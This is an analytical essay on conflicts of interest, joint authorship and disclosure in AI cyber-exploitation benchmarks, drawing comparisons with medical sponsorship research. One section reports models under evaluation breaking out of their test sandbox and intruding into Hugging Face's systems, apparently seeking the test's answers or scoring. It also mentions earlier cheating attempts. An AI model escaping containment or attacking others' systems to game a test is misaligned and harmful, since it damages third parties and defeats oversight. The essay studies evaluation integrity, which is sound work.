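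For the same reason, not every new ExploitGym score is a check on the old ones. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026), for example, uses ExploitGym to test a system of freely downloadable models working in parallel. Its results provide little evidence about whether Mythos Preview really solved 157 tasks.

### When the tested companies run the benchmark

Once a benchmark is public, its authors no longer control how others use it. Doan and Anderson report in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Z.ai all use ExploitGym. If a company publishes an ExploitGym score, the academic authors' independence applies only to the design of the tasks, because the company chose the settings, ran the model and decided whether to publish.

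A company can also change the grading without changing the benchmark's name, as OpenAI apparently did by leaving out the check on the intended flaw. Anyone who compared GPT-5.5's 210 flags with its 120 successes would think it had improved by 75%, though both numbers come from the same runs.

Selective reporting is harder to detect. The best of the five extra GPT-5.4 runs on KEX-bench solved 52% of the Linux tasks, while the average was 41%. A company that ran a test five times and published only the best score could gain 11 points without improving its model or reporting a false number. Engineers can also keep adjusting prompts and agent software until the score rises. Some of those changes will also help with real exploits, but others will only raise the benchmark score.

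Training has the largest potential effect. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes a model that could trigger flaws on ExploitBench but got no further. After training on exploit writing, it gained some control inside the sandbox but still couldn't escape. This progress may reflect real skill, and it is legitimate for developers to train models for security work. But if the training included the benchmark's own flaws, or very similar ones, the score would overstate how well the model handles unfamiliar software.

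Lee and Brumley encourage this use to some extent. They recommend their graders as a source of feedback for training and count it as an advantage that developers can train and test in the same environment. Their changing memory layouts stop a model from copying an old exploit with its addresses filled in, but a model can still reuse a method it learned in training. Setting some flaws aside for testing only would help, but they didn't do this. Without held-out flaws, ExploitBench's early scores are probably its most trustworthy, because developers couldn't train on its environments before it came out.

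### ExploitGym and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running several advanced models on ExploitGym with their cyber safeguards lowered. The models found a vulnerability in their isolated environment, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Doan and Anderson report that the models were looking for the test's answers. METR's investigators later thought the models were mainly trying to understand how the scoring worked.

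Jingxuan He, one of the Berkeley authors, told Doan and Anderson that models had tried to cheat on ExploitGym before, but only within the test environment and the files provided. The authors had expected models to look for shortcuts and designed a way to detect them, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack. A judge that reads the record afterwards can reject a score, but it can't stop the model from breaking into someone else's computers.

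The attack reached a copy of CyberGym in a customer's account on Modal, a cloud platform. He said he didn't know who had put it there, but whoever did had left it open to anyone on the internet.

He called for a new way of testing advanced models, in which evaluators assume that a model may leave its intended route and use more secure testing software. He also wants safer programming languages and formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified. He thinks that in the future developers should have to provide "formal guarantees" that an AI system can't exploit the software. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, recommended closer monitoring and control of the agents, because isolation alone isn't enough.

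Monitoring and stronger isolation are more urgent than proofs. Proofs could eventually protect small, critical parts of a test environment, but evaluators can't wait for someone to verify a whole operating system. The precautions will also make evaluations more expensive to repeat. A large developer can afford a heavily guarded laboratory with staff watching every run, but a university group may not be able to. Some of the teams with the fewest ties to the companies may therefore find it harder to check the companies' results.

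## Whether institutions with different interests keep each other honest

If safe testing costs so much that fewer outside teams can repeat a cyber evaluation, readers will depend more on checks within the team that ran it. ExploitGym has employees of three competing AI companies among its authors. Competitors might stop one another from skewing the results.

The argument for joint authorship goes like this:

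1. The institutions want different results.
2. Each can see the parts of the work where another might tilt the result.
3. Each can object, and can withdraw if the others ignore it.
4. Outsiders would notice if an institution withdrew.
5. So someone will probably catch a bias towards any one of them.

The conclusion needs all four assumptions, so modest doubts about each can weaken it a lot. Suppose a rival has a 50% chance of being able to see a biased step, a 50% chance of recognising the bias if it can see the step, and an 80% chance of getting the bias fixed if it recognises it. That rival will stop the bias 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 20% of the time, and two such rivals working separately will stop it 1 − 0.8² = 36% of the time. The bias usually survives, even though each step has at least a 50% chance of working. These numbers are invented, and a 36% chance of exposure might still deter a company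 from trying to bias the evaluation.

### Rivals with something to fight over

Anthropic and OpenAI had reason to watch each other, because they had the two strongest models in ExploitGym and would both have liked to come first. The mix of tasks affected the gap between them. ExploitGym counts every task equally, and more than half of its tasks involve everyday software. If the three kinds of software had counted equally instead, Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 would have shrunk from 4.1 percentage points to about 2.6.

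Google had less at stake in the ranking because Gemini 3.1 Pro was far from the top. Its employees may have been the fairest judges of a dispute between the other two companies, but with so little at stake they also had the least reason to start one.

Competitors can also trade favours, each ignoring settings that favour the other's model. Nothing suggests that this happened in ExploitGym, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already cooperate through the Frontier Model Forum and might not want to quarrel over one benchmark. Still, first place on a widely reported test is probably worth more to a company than a competitor's goodwill, so the first assumption seems fairly safe for the ranking.

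### What a co-author can see

The second assumption is much weaker, because companies hide their unreleased models from each other. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview itself, and only a Claude model judged the attempts. Competitors therefore probably saw least of the runs that could most easily have favoured Anthropic.

Partners can also hide their roles from each other. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the mathematicians didn't know that OpenAI was paying for the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Any who might have objected therefore had no chance to. The arrangement became public on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) adds that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the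 problems.

A bias may look like an ordinary choice, even to co-authors who can see everything. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examined embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that computers can compare meanings. Most of the models had a reported score above their median score across plausible prompts. Developers can get such a score innocently, by reporting the prompt that worked best while they were building the model. A co-author reading that prompt would find nothing wrong with it, and would have to run many others to discover the bias.

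The academics can act as go-betweens, since each company may show them records that it would never show a competitor. A company also doesn't need to see everything to notice a problem, because it knows its own model. If GPT-5.5 had solved only 40 tasks, OpenAI's employees would surely have suspected a bad setup.

A company is well placed to catch a mistake that lowers its own model's score, but poorly placed to catch one that raises a competitor's. When companies build an evaluation together, the results should therefore show their models at close to their best. That is useful when testing for dangerous abilities, because a score that is too low can give false reassurance.

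It also produces fairer comparisons than developers usually do. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. Developers reran the competing models under one setup in only 8 of the reports, and copied some or all of the competitors' scores from other reports in 22.

Developers outside the group don't get this protection, and Z.ai had nobody to speak up for GLM-5.1 in ExploitGym. Outsiders can lose out, as they did on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that developers of open models sometimes received less than half as much data from the site as proprietary developers did, partly because the site showed their models less often. Although the big developers were competing for first place, they had little reason to complain about an advantage they all shared.

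Outsiders can catch some biases without help from the authors. Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 Maverick in the same contest, and critics accused the company of manipulation because the version it released was substantially different. Critics could compare the two because the released model was public. Nobody except Anthropic's approved users could make that comparison for Mythos Preview.

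### Objecting and walking out

A co-author who spots a problem needs some way to get it fixed. The companies can withhold their models and the academics can refuse to publish, but the academics' threat is weaker. Without Mythos Preview, they would have lost their headline result, whereas Anthropic could have gone to another benchmark. The academics therefore had the most to lose by withdrawing, even though they had the widest view of the project.

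A company can also create bias by threatening to withdraw, since it can use the threat to demand a more favorable setting for its own model as easily as to reject an unfair one. A defender of joint authorship could reply that the threats balance out, because the academics can tell each company that the others won't accept special treatment. This is plausible if everyone has agreed to the same rules in advance.

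In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview got special treatment, with its own instruction file and a single judge, even though OpenAI and Google had employees on the author list. Those employees may not have known or may not have minded. They may also have objected and settled for having the differences disclosed, which would be a partial success for mutual checking. Wang and colleagues don't describe any discussion of the matter, so readers can't tell which happened.

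Outsiders might not notice a withdrawal, because an author list only shows who stayed. If a company left before anyone had announced the project, readers might assume that nobody had invited it. A missing model wouldn't reveal much either, since the team might have lacked money or access. A large company that felt cheated could complain in public, but an academic who needs that company's next model would find it much harder to do so.

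Having competitors on the author list protects readers reasonably well against a test that treats one of those competitors' models unfairly, but less well against undisclosed favours in confidential runs.

### Interests that the companies share

Mutual checking also requires that somebody loses from the bias. If every company gains from it, none of them has a reason to object, and adding a fourth or fifth company won't help.

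| Interest | Who has it | Likely push on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that models are powerful | Developers | Up |
| Avoiding limits on a model's release | Developers | Down, especially near a danger threshold |
| Showing that safeguards work | Developers | Down when safeguards are on |
| Selling defensive products | Developers and security firms | Up |
| Shaping regulation | Developers | Up or down, depending on the rule |
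| Keeping access to models | Academics | Towards whatever the developers want |
| Publication and citation | Academics | Towards a striking result that leaves room for progress |

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on AI testing, describes how companies advertise capability scores to attract customers and investors. Developers want higher scores on most benchmarks, but hacking scores are different. Wang and colleagues themselves caution that a higher ExploitGym score doesn't necessarily mean a better or safer model. A developer might want its model to outscore every competitor but stay just below the developer's own danger threshold.

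Readers can't correct for shared bias by subtracting a few points from every score. ExploitGym provides some evidence against a shared upward bias, because its choice to count successes rather than captured flags lowered every model's total.

The companies' interest in effective safeguards is easier to see in ExploitGym. With OpenAI's normal filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. But Wang and colleagues tested this with their default prompt, which told the model what the task was. A real attacker would disguise the request or split it into harmless-looking pieces. The test is good evidence that the filters stop someone who asks openly, but very weak evidence that they would stop someone more determined.

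A harder test would have been more informative, but none of the companies had much reason to ask for one. Anthropic and Google might have welcomed seeing OpenAI's filters fail, but they might then have faced the same test themselves.

Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, showed how competitors can use the same scores for a common purpose. In *The AI Security Landscape* (2026), his testimony to a US House subcommittee, he reported that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete every task in the hacking benchmark Cybench, and that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in a simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. He then recommended using AI for cyber defence, citing Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted-access programme as examples.

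He told Congress that these abilities followed a long-standing trend, and that policymakers should build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. He also warned about foreign competitors who train models on the outputs of American ones. High scores therefore supported the case for the members' defensive products and for action against these competitors, but not for new restrictions on the members.

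Six competitors fund the Forum, which Meserole runs, and they have little reason to correct one another on these points. He may well be right about all of them. He also said that he wouldn't lobby for specific measures, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying. However, one of his main pieces of evidence for the trend is weaker than it sounds, because the forecast he cites was for SWE-bench Verified, a test of ordinary software engineering.

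Some security firms also have an interest in discrediting free tests. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Slater, co-founder of Armadin, which stages AI attacks to find weaknesses, called public cyber benchmarks "useless". His agents had beaten all of them within four weeks, so he has a point, but his firm, like Irregular, could gain if customers lost faith in public benchmarks.

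A contractor that works for several competitors has reason not to favour any one of them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Scale AI, which supplies training data, ranked models from developers including its customers OpenAI and Cohere. If Scale AI had favoured OpenAI, Cohere could have complained or taken its business elsewhere. A developer that wasn't a customer would have had much less influence.

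Academics don't sell models, so they seem well placed to resist the companies' shared interests, but they also want access and citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Among papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% of those with industry funding were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. The funding may not be the cause, since companies may pick researchers who would have done well anyway. Still, these figures give ambitious academics little reason to avoid industry.

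Academics' interest in citations also affects how hard they make a benchmark. Other researchers soon lose interest in a test that every model passes or every model fails. A benchmark benefits its creators most when the best model does surprisingly well but most of the tasks remain unsolved. ExploitGym's results fit this description, though they may also be an accurate measurement.

### What sponsorship does to medical research

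Medicine has much better evidence on sponsorship than AI research does, because companies have paid for trials of their own products for decades. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method of studying sponsorship, in which researchers collect trials in one area of medicine and compare the outcomes of those with industry funding to the outcomes of the rest.

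In the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers covering more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), though the reviewers rated that evidence as low quality. The results on harmful side effects were too uncertain to show a difference.

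These ratios describe how often results were favourable. If 60 of 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 76 of 100 sponsored studies would. This doesn't mean that sponsored products looked 27% more effective. Some of the papers reported effect sizes, but Lundh and colleagues couldn't combine them.

The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of the standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. So the standard checks didn't detect whatever caused the difference. A company can, for example, run a trial that passes every check but compares its drug with a weak alternative. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83), so some of the bias was probably in how the results were written up.

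None of this separates company-only work from mixed work. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It examined 600 trials, 409 of which had some industry funding. The conclusions favoured the sponsor's product in 92.1% of trials with industry funding alone and 80.2% of those with mixed funding.

That 12-point difference is consistent with mutual checking, but it could also arise if companies fully fund the trials they expect to succeed and share the cost of riskier ones. Covid-19 trials were less likely to be funded by industry alone and also less likely to favour the sponsor, so the subject of a trial explains some of the gap. Even with mixed funding, four in five trials favoured the sponsor.

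Among industry-funded trials, the conclusions favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with an author from industry and 78.8% of those without one. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for funding, because companies probably involve their own staff most in the trials that matter most to them. It still suggests that including outside authors doesn't cancel out the effect of including industry authors.

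### Industry ties in research on technology

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals and found that 49% had an author with recent ties to a large technology company, though only 20% of the papers disclosed any such tie. The papers with ties received about twice as much attention on average.

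Bak-Coleman and colleagues also found that ties to industry were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves. They can't show that company money caused this difference. But if it did, checking each paper on its own would not have revealed the problem, because every paper could be accurate. In cyber evaluation, the equivalent would be many good tests of what models can do and very few of whether a determined attacker can get around a company's safeguards.

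Peer review may not help much either. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with industry ties handled about a third of the papers whose academic editor they could identify, and none of those ties appeared in the published work. In a small field like exploit research, reviewers who understand the work may well depend on the same companies as the authors.

Two recent AI benchmarks tested directly for favouritism towards a developer's own models. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) had nine models carry out 178 real requests from scientists. Three AI judges then scored the work out of ten without knowing which model had done it. As judges, GPT-5.6 Sol favoured its own work by 0.83 points and Grok 4.5 favoured its own by 0.11.

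If the other two judges had no bias for or against GPT-5.6 Sol, its self-preference raised its average by 0.83 / 3, or about 0.28 points. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first on the combined score, although two of the three judges put Claude Opus 5 first. The mixed panel made the self-preference visible and reduced its effect but did not remove it, which is a good reason to publish each judge's scores separately. ExploitGym's judges answered a narrower yes-or-no question, so they probably had less room for self-preference.

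*SemVerBench* (2026) tests whether models understand the rules that programs use to choose compatible versions of other software. Models from several developers proposed many of its questions, and no model did significantly better on questions from its own developer's models. Gemini did worse on them, scoring 70.0%, compared with 83.9% on questions from other developers' models.

This result is mildly reassuring about ExploitGym's use of Claude to write some of its inputs. But each family had only 60 questions, and GPT-4.1's ten-point advantage on its own questions was not statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also doesn't show what a company's employees would do, because the questions were written by models, which have no financial stake in the results.

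There is also some evidence that a developer's involvement raises scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites 2024 research in which outside evaluations often produced substantially lower scores than developers had reported. The developers may have exaggerated, or they may just have been better at using their own models.

### What carries over to a scored benchmark

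The most useful lesson from medicine is that bias can enter before anyone measures anything. A benchmark team chooses the tasks, the time limit and the agent software, just as a drug company chooses the comparison treatment and the dose. Even a flawless grading program can't correct for those choices. Authors can also slant their description of an accurate score, much as the sponsored trials' conclusions sometimes went beyond their results.

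The Cochrane review's figure of 1.27 can't be used to adjust benchmark scores, because the incentives differ. The trials' sponsors nearly always wanted results that favoured their products. ExploitGym tested products from three participating companies at once, so favouring one could harm another. It also measured an ability that a company might prefer to play down.

A benchmark is also much easier to check than a drug trial. Repeating a trial can take years and requires new patients, while another team with enough money can rerun a benchmark on a public model within days. Few teams do. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9%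 of cases. Those differences needn't be anyone's fault, but they could easily hide a bias.

### Earned credibility and borrowed prestige

Joint authorship can make a result more believable in two ways. An institution can earn credibility for a paper by making errors less likely, for example by checking the grader or rerunning the attempts. It can also lend the paper prestige, if its name impresses readers but its staff did no such work. To separate the two, a reader can imagine removing the name from the author list and leaving the work unchanged. The evidence would be just as good, so any trust lost would have come from prestige.

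In medicine, company staff often do important work on trials that have an academic first author. Siena and colleagues found an industry author on 59% of the 600 trials, but an industry first author on only 4.5%. Industry analysts worked on the data in nearly half of the trials. A reader who checked only the first author's affiliation would usually see a university or hospital and would not know who had done the analysis.

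Prestige can flow from companies to academics too, so both sides of a joint benchmark can gain even if nobody checks anything.

Readers do react to these labels. For *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent 503 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. They randomly varied how rigorous each trial was and what the summary disclosed about its funding. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that 269 took part.

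The doctors could tell rigorous trials from weak ones and had more confidence in the rigorous ones. But Kesselheim and colleagues concluded that industry funding made the doctors less willing to believe a trial or act on it, however rigorous it was. Funding from the US National Institutes of Health inspired the most confidence, according to the summary in NEJM Clinician.

This worried Kesselheim and colleagues, who thought a trial's rigour should matter more to its credibility than its funding, according to the Petrie-Flom Center (2012), a health-law centre at Harvard. Readers would need to see everything that makes a trial rigorous to judge it that way, and the Cochrane review suggests that they can't. Sponsored trials favoured the sponsor more often even though they passed the usual checks. The doctors' extra caution therefore looks reasonable if it was modest, but ignoring a large, careful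 trial because a company paid for it would be a mistake.

The doctors knew the trials were invented and that the study was about funding disclosures, so some may have been more suspicious than they would be at work. The experiment also varied funding rather than authorship, so it can't show how readers react to a mixed list of authors. People may trust a paper by Berkeley and Anthropic less than one by Berkeley alone, or they may trust it more because they assume Berkeley kept Anthropic honest.

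In a similar experiment, researchers could give security professionals the same summary of a cyber benchmark, randomly varying the quality of the grading and whether the authors come from universities, a company or both. They shouldn't reveal the purpose until afterwards. If mixed authorship raised trust equally for good and bad grading, the extra trust would come from the institutions' prestige.

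### How to measure the effect of mixed authorship

None of these studies measured how mixed authorship affects the results of an AI cyber evaluation. The large body of medical evidence comes from a very different kind of test, and there is little evidence from AI benchmarks, which are more similar to cyber evaluations.

The simplest way to measure it would be to have a joint team and an outside team test the same public models on the same benchmark. Some of the models should come from companies with staff on the joint team, and others from companies without. Favouritism would then be:

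(joint score − outside score, for participants' models) − (joint score − outside score, for other models)

Suppose a participant's model scores 30% with the joint team and 24% with the outsiders, while another company's model scores 12% and 10%. The estimate is (30 − 24) − (12 − 10) = 4 points. The subtraction removes anything that raises every model's score equally, such as faster computers. It also removes any bias that the companies share, so researchers would also have to look at each gap separately.

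A positive result wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated, because company staff may know how to get more out of their own models. To test this, the outside team could repeat its runs with the joint team's exact settings. If its scores rose to match, the settings would explain the gap, and readers could decide whether those settings were fair. If the gap remained, the more likely causes would be discarded attempts, lenient grading or a different version of the model.

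Benchmark authors could also measure how companies' advice affects each model's score. They could fix their settings before any company commented on them, run all the models, then run them again on the same tasks after taking the advice, and compare the scores. This would double the cost, but rerunning even a random sample of tasks would help. With 200 tasks per version, a ten-point change in the score of a model that solves about 17% of them would probably be distinguishable from chance, but a change of two or three points wouldn't.

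Researchers could instead compare published results, which would take less work. The database behind *Evaluation Cards* already has a field for whether a result came from the developer, a third party or a collaboration. Finding enough matched cases would be difficult, because nearly all the pairings Reuel and colleagues examined had results from only one party.

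## What authors disclose about funding, roles and interests

Readers depend on authors to disclose who did what and on what terms, even when a database labels a result as a collaboration. Cyber benchmark papers usually describe their tasks in great detail but their funding in only a sentence or two.

### What a full disclosure contains

To judge how independent an evaluation was, a reader needs answers on seven subjects.

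| Subject | What authors should report | What it helps a reader judge |
|---|---|---|
| Funding, credits and free computing | Who gave them, how much, on what conditions and until when | Financial independence |
| Jobs, shares and consulting | Current and recent ties, plus pending applications and contracts | Organisational independence and personal ties |
| Design, running and grading | Who did each job for each model, and how many attempts they restarted or discarded | Control of the method |
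| Terms of access | Model version, active safeguards and time limits | Independence of access |
| Rights over the paper | Who could comment on, cut or delay it, and what they changed | Control of publication |
| Early sight of the tasks | Who saw which tasks, and whether this was before the model's training ended | Whether the developer could have trained the model on the test |
| Differences between runs | Extra instructions, time, attempts or judges for any model | Control of the method |

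Developers' early access to the tasks can distort a score even if the evaluators are independent. For example, a team with no ties to any company might post its tasks online, where developers could collect them as training data.

The value of free credits matters because small gifts create little dependence. For *CVE-Bench*, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) had AI agents attack 40 web applications with known flaws, and running the benchmark cost less than $100. Free credits worth that much would earn a company little goodwill. For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' cost estimates for the six models other than Mythos Preview total about $100 per task, or $90,000 for all 898 tasks. A university group given that much in free credits would have good reason to stay on friendly terms with the donors.

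Authors should write "none" when they have no funding, roles or interests to report. If they leave one of these out, a reader can't tell whether they had no ties or didn't think to mention them.

### What seven papers report

Disclosure varies a lot, even among papers on similar subjects. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built *Cybench* from 40 hacking-contest tasks. *CyberGym* (2025) is the Berkeley benchmark that ExploitGym grew out of, and *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) also tests whether agents can repair flaws. The table covers the acknowledgements, contribution notes and closing statements of these three papers and four others. "Not stated" means only that the authors don't mention the subject in those sections.

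| Paper | Funding and other support | Who did what | Competing interests and rights over the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench, by Zhang and colleagues | Open Philanthropy; amount not stated | Described for each author | Not stated |
| CVE-Bench, by Zhu and colleagues | Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences; computing from CloudLab | US AISI contributed to development; otherwise not stated | Not stated |
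| *CyberGym* | US National Science Foundation, "in part" | Not stated | Not stated |
| *CyberGym-E2E* | UC Noyce Initiative, "in part" | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's framework, by Rodriguez and colleagues | Access to Pattern Labs' tasks and platform; payment not stated | Outside helpers thanked; authors' roles not stated | Employer shown; otherwise not stated |
| ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues | Not stated | Described by group | Employers shown; otherwise not stated |
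| ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley | Credits from Anthropic; amount not stated | Authors claim all the experiments | Employers shown; authors deny outside influence on the results |

Zhang and colleagues give by far the best account of who did what. They describe what each of 27 people did, often including how many tasks they contributed, and name six who led or helped run the experiments. Wang and colleagues don't do this for their seven company co-authors, though it would have taken only half a page.

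Readers can't always tell from a funder's name what interests are behind the money. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI, helped pay for both Cybench and CVE-Bench. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, whose Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on Cybench when models worked without hints, at 17.5%. This tie very probably didn't affect the scores, and OpenAI's models came first on Cybench's other two measures.

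CyberGym and CyberGym-E2E each name one source of support and say it funded the work "in part", so readers can't tell who paid for the rest. The remainder may be ordinary university salaries. CyberGym's acknowledgement also distances the National Science Foundation's "industry partners" from the paper's conclusions but doesn't name those partners.

In Google DeepMind's framework, Rodriguez and seven colleagues all give the company as their employer, so the framework is clearly not an outside assessment. They thank four people at Pattern Labs for access to its platform and tasks, but don't say whether Google paid for it. They describe the tasks as not public, but Google had access to them and ran them in its own agent software as well as Pattern Labs'. Authors should make clear whether "not public" also means unknown to the developer.

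The May preprint of ExploitGym has no funding or competing-interest statement. Wang and colleagues ran some experiments on large Google Cloud machines but don't report whether Google charged them. They also don't report whether the company co-authors held shares in their employers, as staff at AI companies often do.

Of the seven papers, only Lee and Brumley's directly addresses a developer's influence on its results, though Anthropic's account of who ran the Claude models contradicts Lee and Brumley's. They also mention a "collaboration agreement" for Mythos Preview, but their ethics statement doesn't describe its terms. The "Open Science" appendix in their preprint contains only a conference's instructions for writing one, which are to list everything a reader would need to check the paper and to justify whatever the authors can't share. A completed appendix would have been the natural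 place to explain why Lee and Brumley withheld the Mythos Preview transcripts.

These omissions are not evidence of wrongdoing, since authors may have had nothing to report or may not have been required to report it. Several of these papers include careful statements on ethics or impact, but these deal mainly with whether the benchmark could help criminals. Security researchers have a much stronger tradition of disclosing vulnerabilities responsibly than of disclosing their own interests.

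### What conferences and journals require

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, requires authors to declare the funding for their work and any related financial interests outside it. Credits from a company would count as funding, and an author's shares in that company would be a competing interest. However, NeurIPS tells authors to leave these disclosures out of the version they submit for anonymous review, so only later readers can take them into account.

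NeurIPS's disclosure rule didn't apply to Cybench and CyberGym, which appeared at ICLR, or to CVE-Bench, which appeared at ICML. ICLR's template makes a section on author contributions optional, and Cybench includes one while CyberGym does not.

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, asks authors whose papers are accepted to disclose their grants and any financial interests related to the research. One of its examples, a professor who is also an executive at a malware-analysis company, closely resembles Brumley's position at Bugcrowd, so a paper like ExploitBench would need to disclose more than an affiliation on the first page. But security conferences usually use "conflict of interest" to mean ties between authors and reviewers, such as a recent paper together.

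Preprints face even fewer disclosure requirements. The preprint server arXiv has traditionally asked for a title, authors, an abstract and a licence, but has not required a form declaring funding or competing interests. Its moderators check whether a paper is suitable for the site but don't review its funding. News coverage and policy discussion often begin with the preprint, so most readers may not see a declaration that first appears in the conference version months later.

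Medical journals ask for much more. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has a form that each author fills in separately. It covers all support for the work since planning began, and other ties from the past three years, including grants, consulting fees, patents, shares, and free equipment or services. The committee also asks authors to describe the sponsor's role in design, analysis, writing and the decision to publish. ExploitGym would have needed 16 forms, and the answers would have filled most of the gaps in the table.

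The Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT) describes authors' work, not their funding. It has 14 roles, including methodology, software, investigation, validation and supervision, and authors can mark each contribution as leading, equal or supporting. An employee who ran a model would be listed under "investigation", and one who arranged access would be listed under "resources". CRediT has no separate role for grading, and its labels don't identify which model someone ran, so benchmark authors would have to add those details themselves.

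The ICMJE form and CRediT, even used together, would not cover who saw the tasks early or which models got special treatment. An AI conference could add those two questions to its existing checklist with almost no extra work. It would also need to check some of the answers, since Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that most authors with industry ties didn't disclose them, even in leading journals.

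### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is the best-known failure of disclosure in AI benchmarking. Epoch AI released the benchmark in November 2024, describing its problems as new and unpublished, and every model it tested solved less than 2% of them. The paper didn't mention OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of about 25% on the benchmark. That same day, Epoch AI revised the paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but didn't disclose in the revision that OpenAI could see the problems.

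The arrangement attracted little attention until January 2025, when a user of the online forum LessWrong complained that many contributors hadn't known about OpenAI's funding. Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, then reported that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly hadn't known that OpenAI would have access its competitors lacked. Most of them weren't sure they would have taken part if they had known.

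Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, replied that its contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI had told only some of the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and it hadn't named the company. Besiroglu accepted that this was a mistake and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed OpenAI's access and its verbal promise not to train on the problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, personally believed OpenAI's score was legitimate, but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

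Later that month Epoch AI published a fuller account. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch AI planned to withhold the solutions to 50 so that it could compare a model's scores on those problems and on the rest. This comparison can detect only a large effect. For a model that scores about 25% overall, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 13 percentage points.

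Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own result from December. The gap is weak evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, because the public model differed from the one tested in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. But OpenAI's access to the problems had not been disclosed at first, so many people were ready to believe that it had trained on them.

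Epoch AI also promised to give future contributors clearer information about funding and access from the outset, and it now describes OpenAI's ownership and access alongside FrontierMath results. The promise to contributors is the more important change, because a mathematician can't take back a problem after handing it over, while readers can still revise their opinion of a score when they learn who paid for the test.

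The contract was a bigger failure than the missing acknowledgement. Epoch AI had accepted a term that barred it from revealing its most important conflict of interest, so it could not have completed a conference disclosure form honestly without breaching the contract. Evaluators should refuse such a term before accepting any money.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Even complete disclosure can have bad effects. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of the coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely before suggesting a figure. Estimators and some advisers earned more for accuracy, but other advisers earned more if the estimator guessed too high.

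| Adviser's incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| A high estimate, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, and the gap between the advice and their own estimates grew from about $3 to about $6. But the advisers had raised their figures by about $4, which more than cancelled out the extra scepticism, so disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off.

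Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Advisers may also feel that a warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same three researchers found a similar pattern with house prices.

Disclosing a conflict of interest may also make people feel pressure to follow the advice. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people trusted advice less after an adviser revealed a conflict, yet were more likely to follow it. Rejecting the advice might have seemed like accusing the adviser of bias. The effect weakened when people could decide in private, as readers of a benchmark paper normally do.

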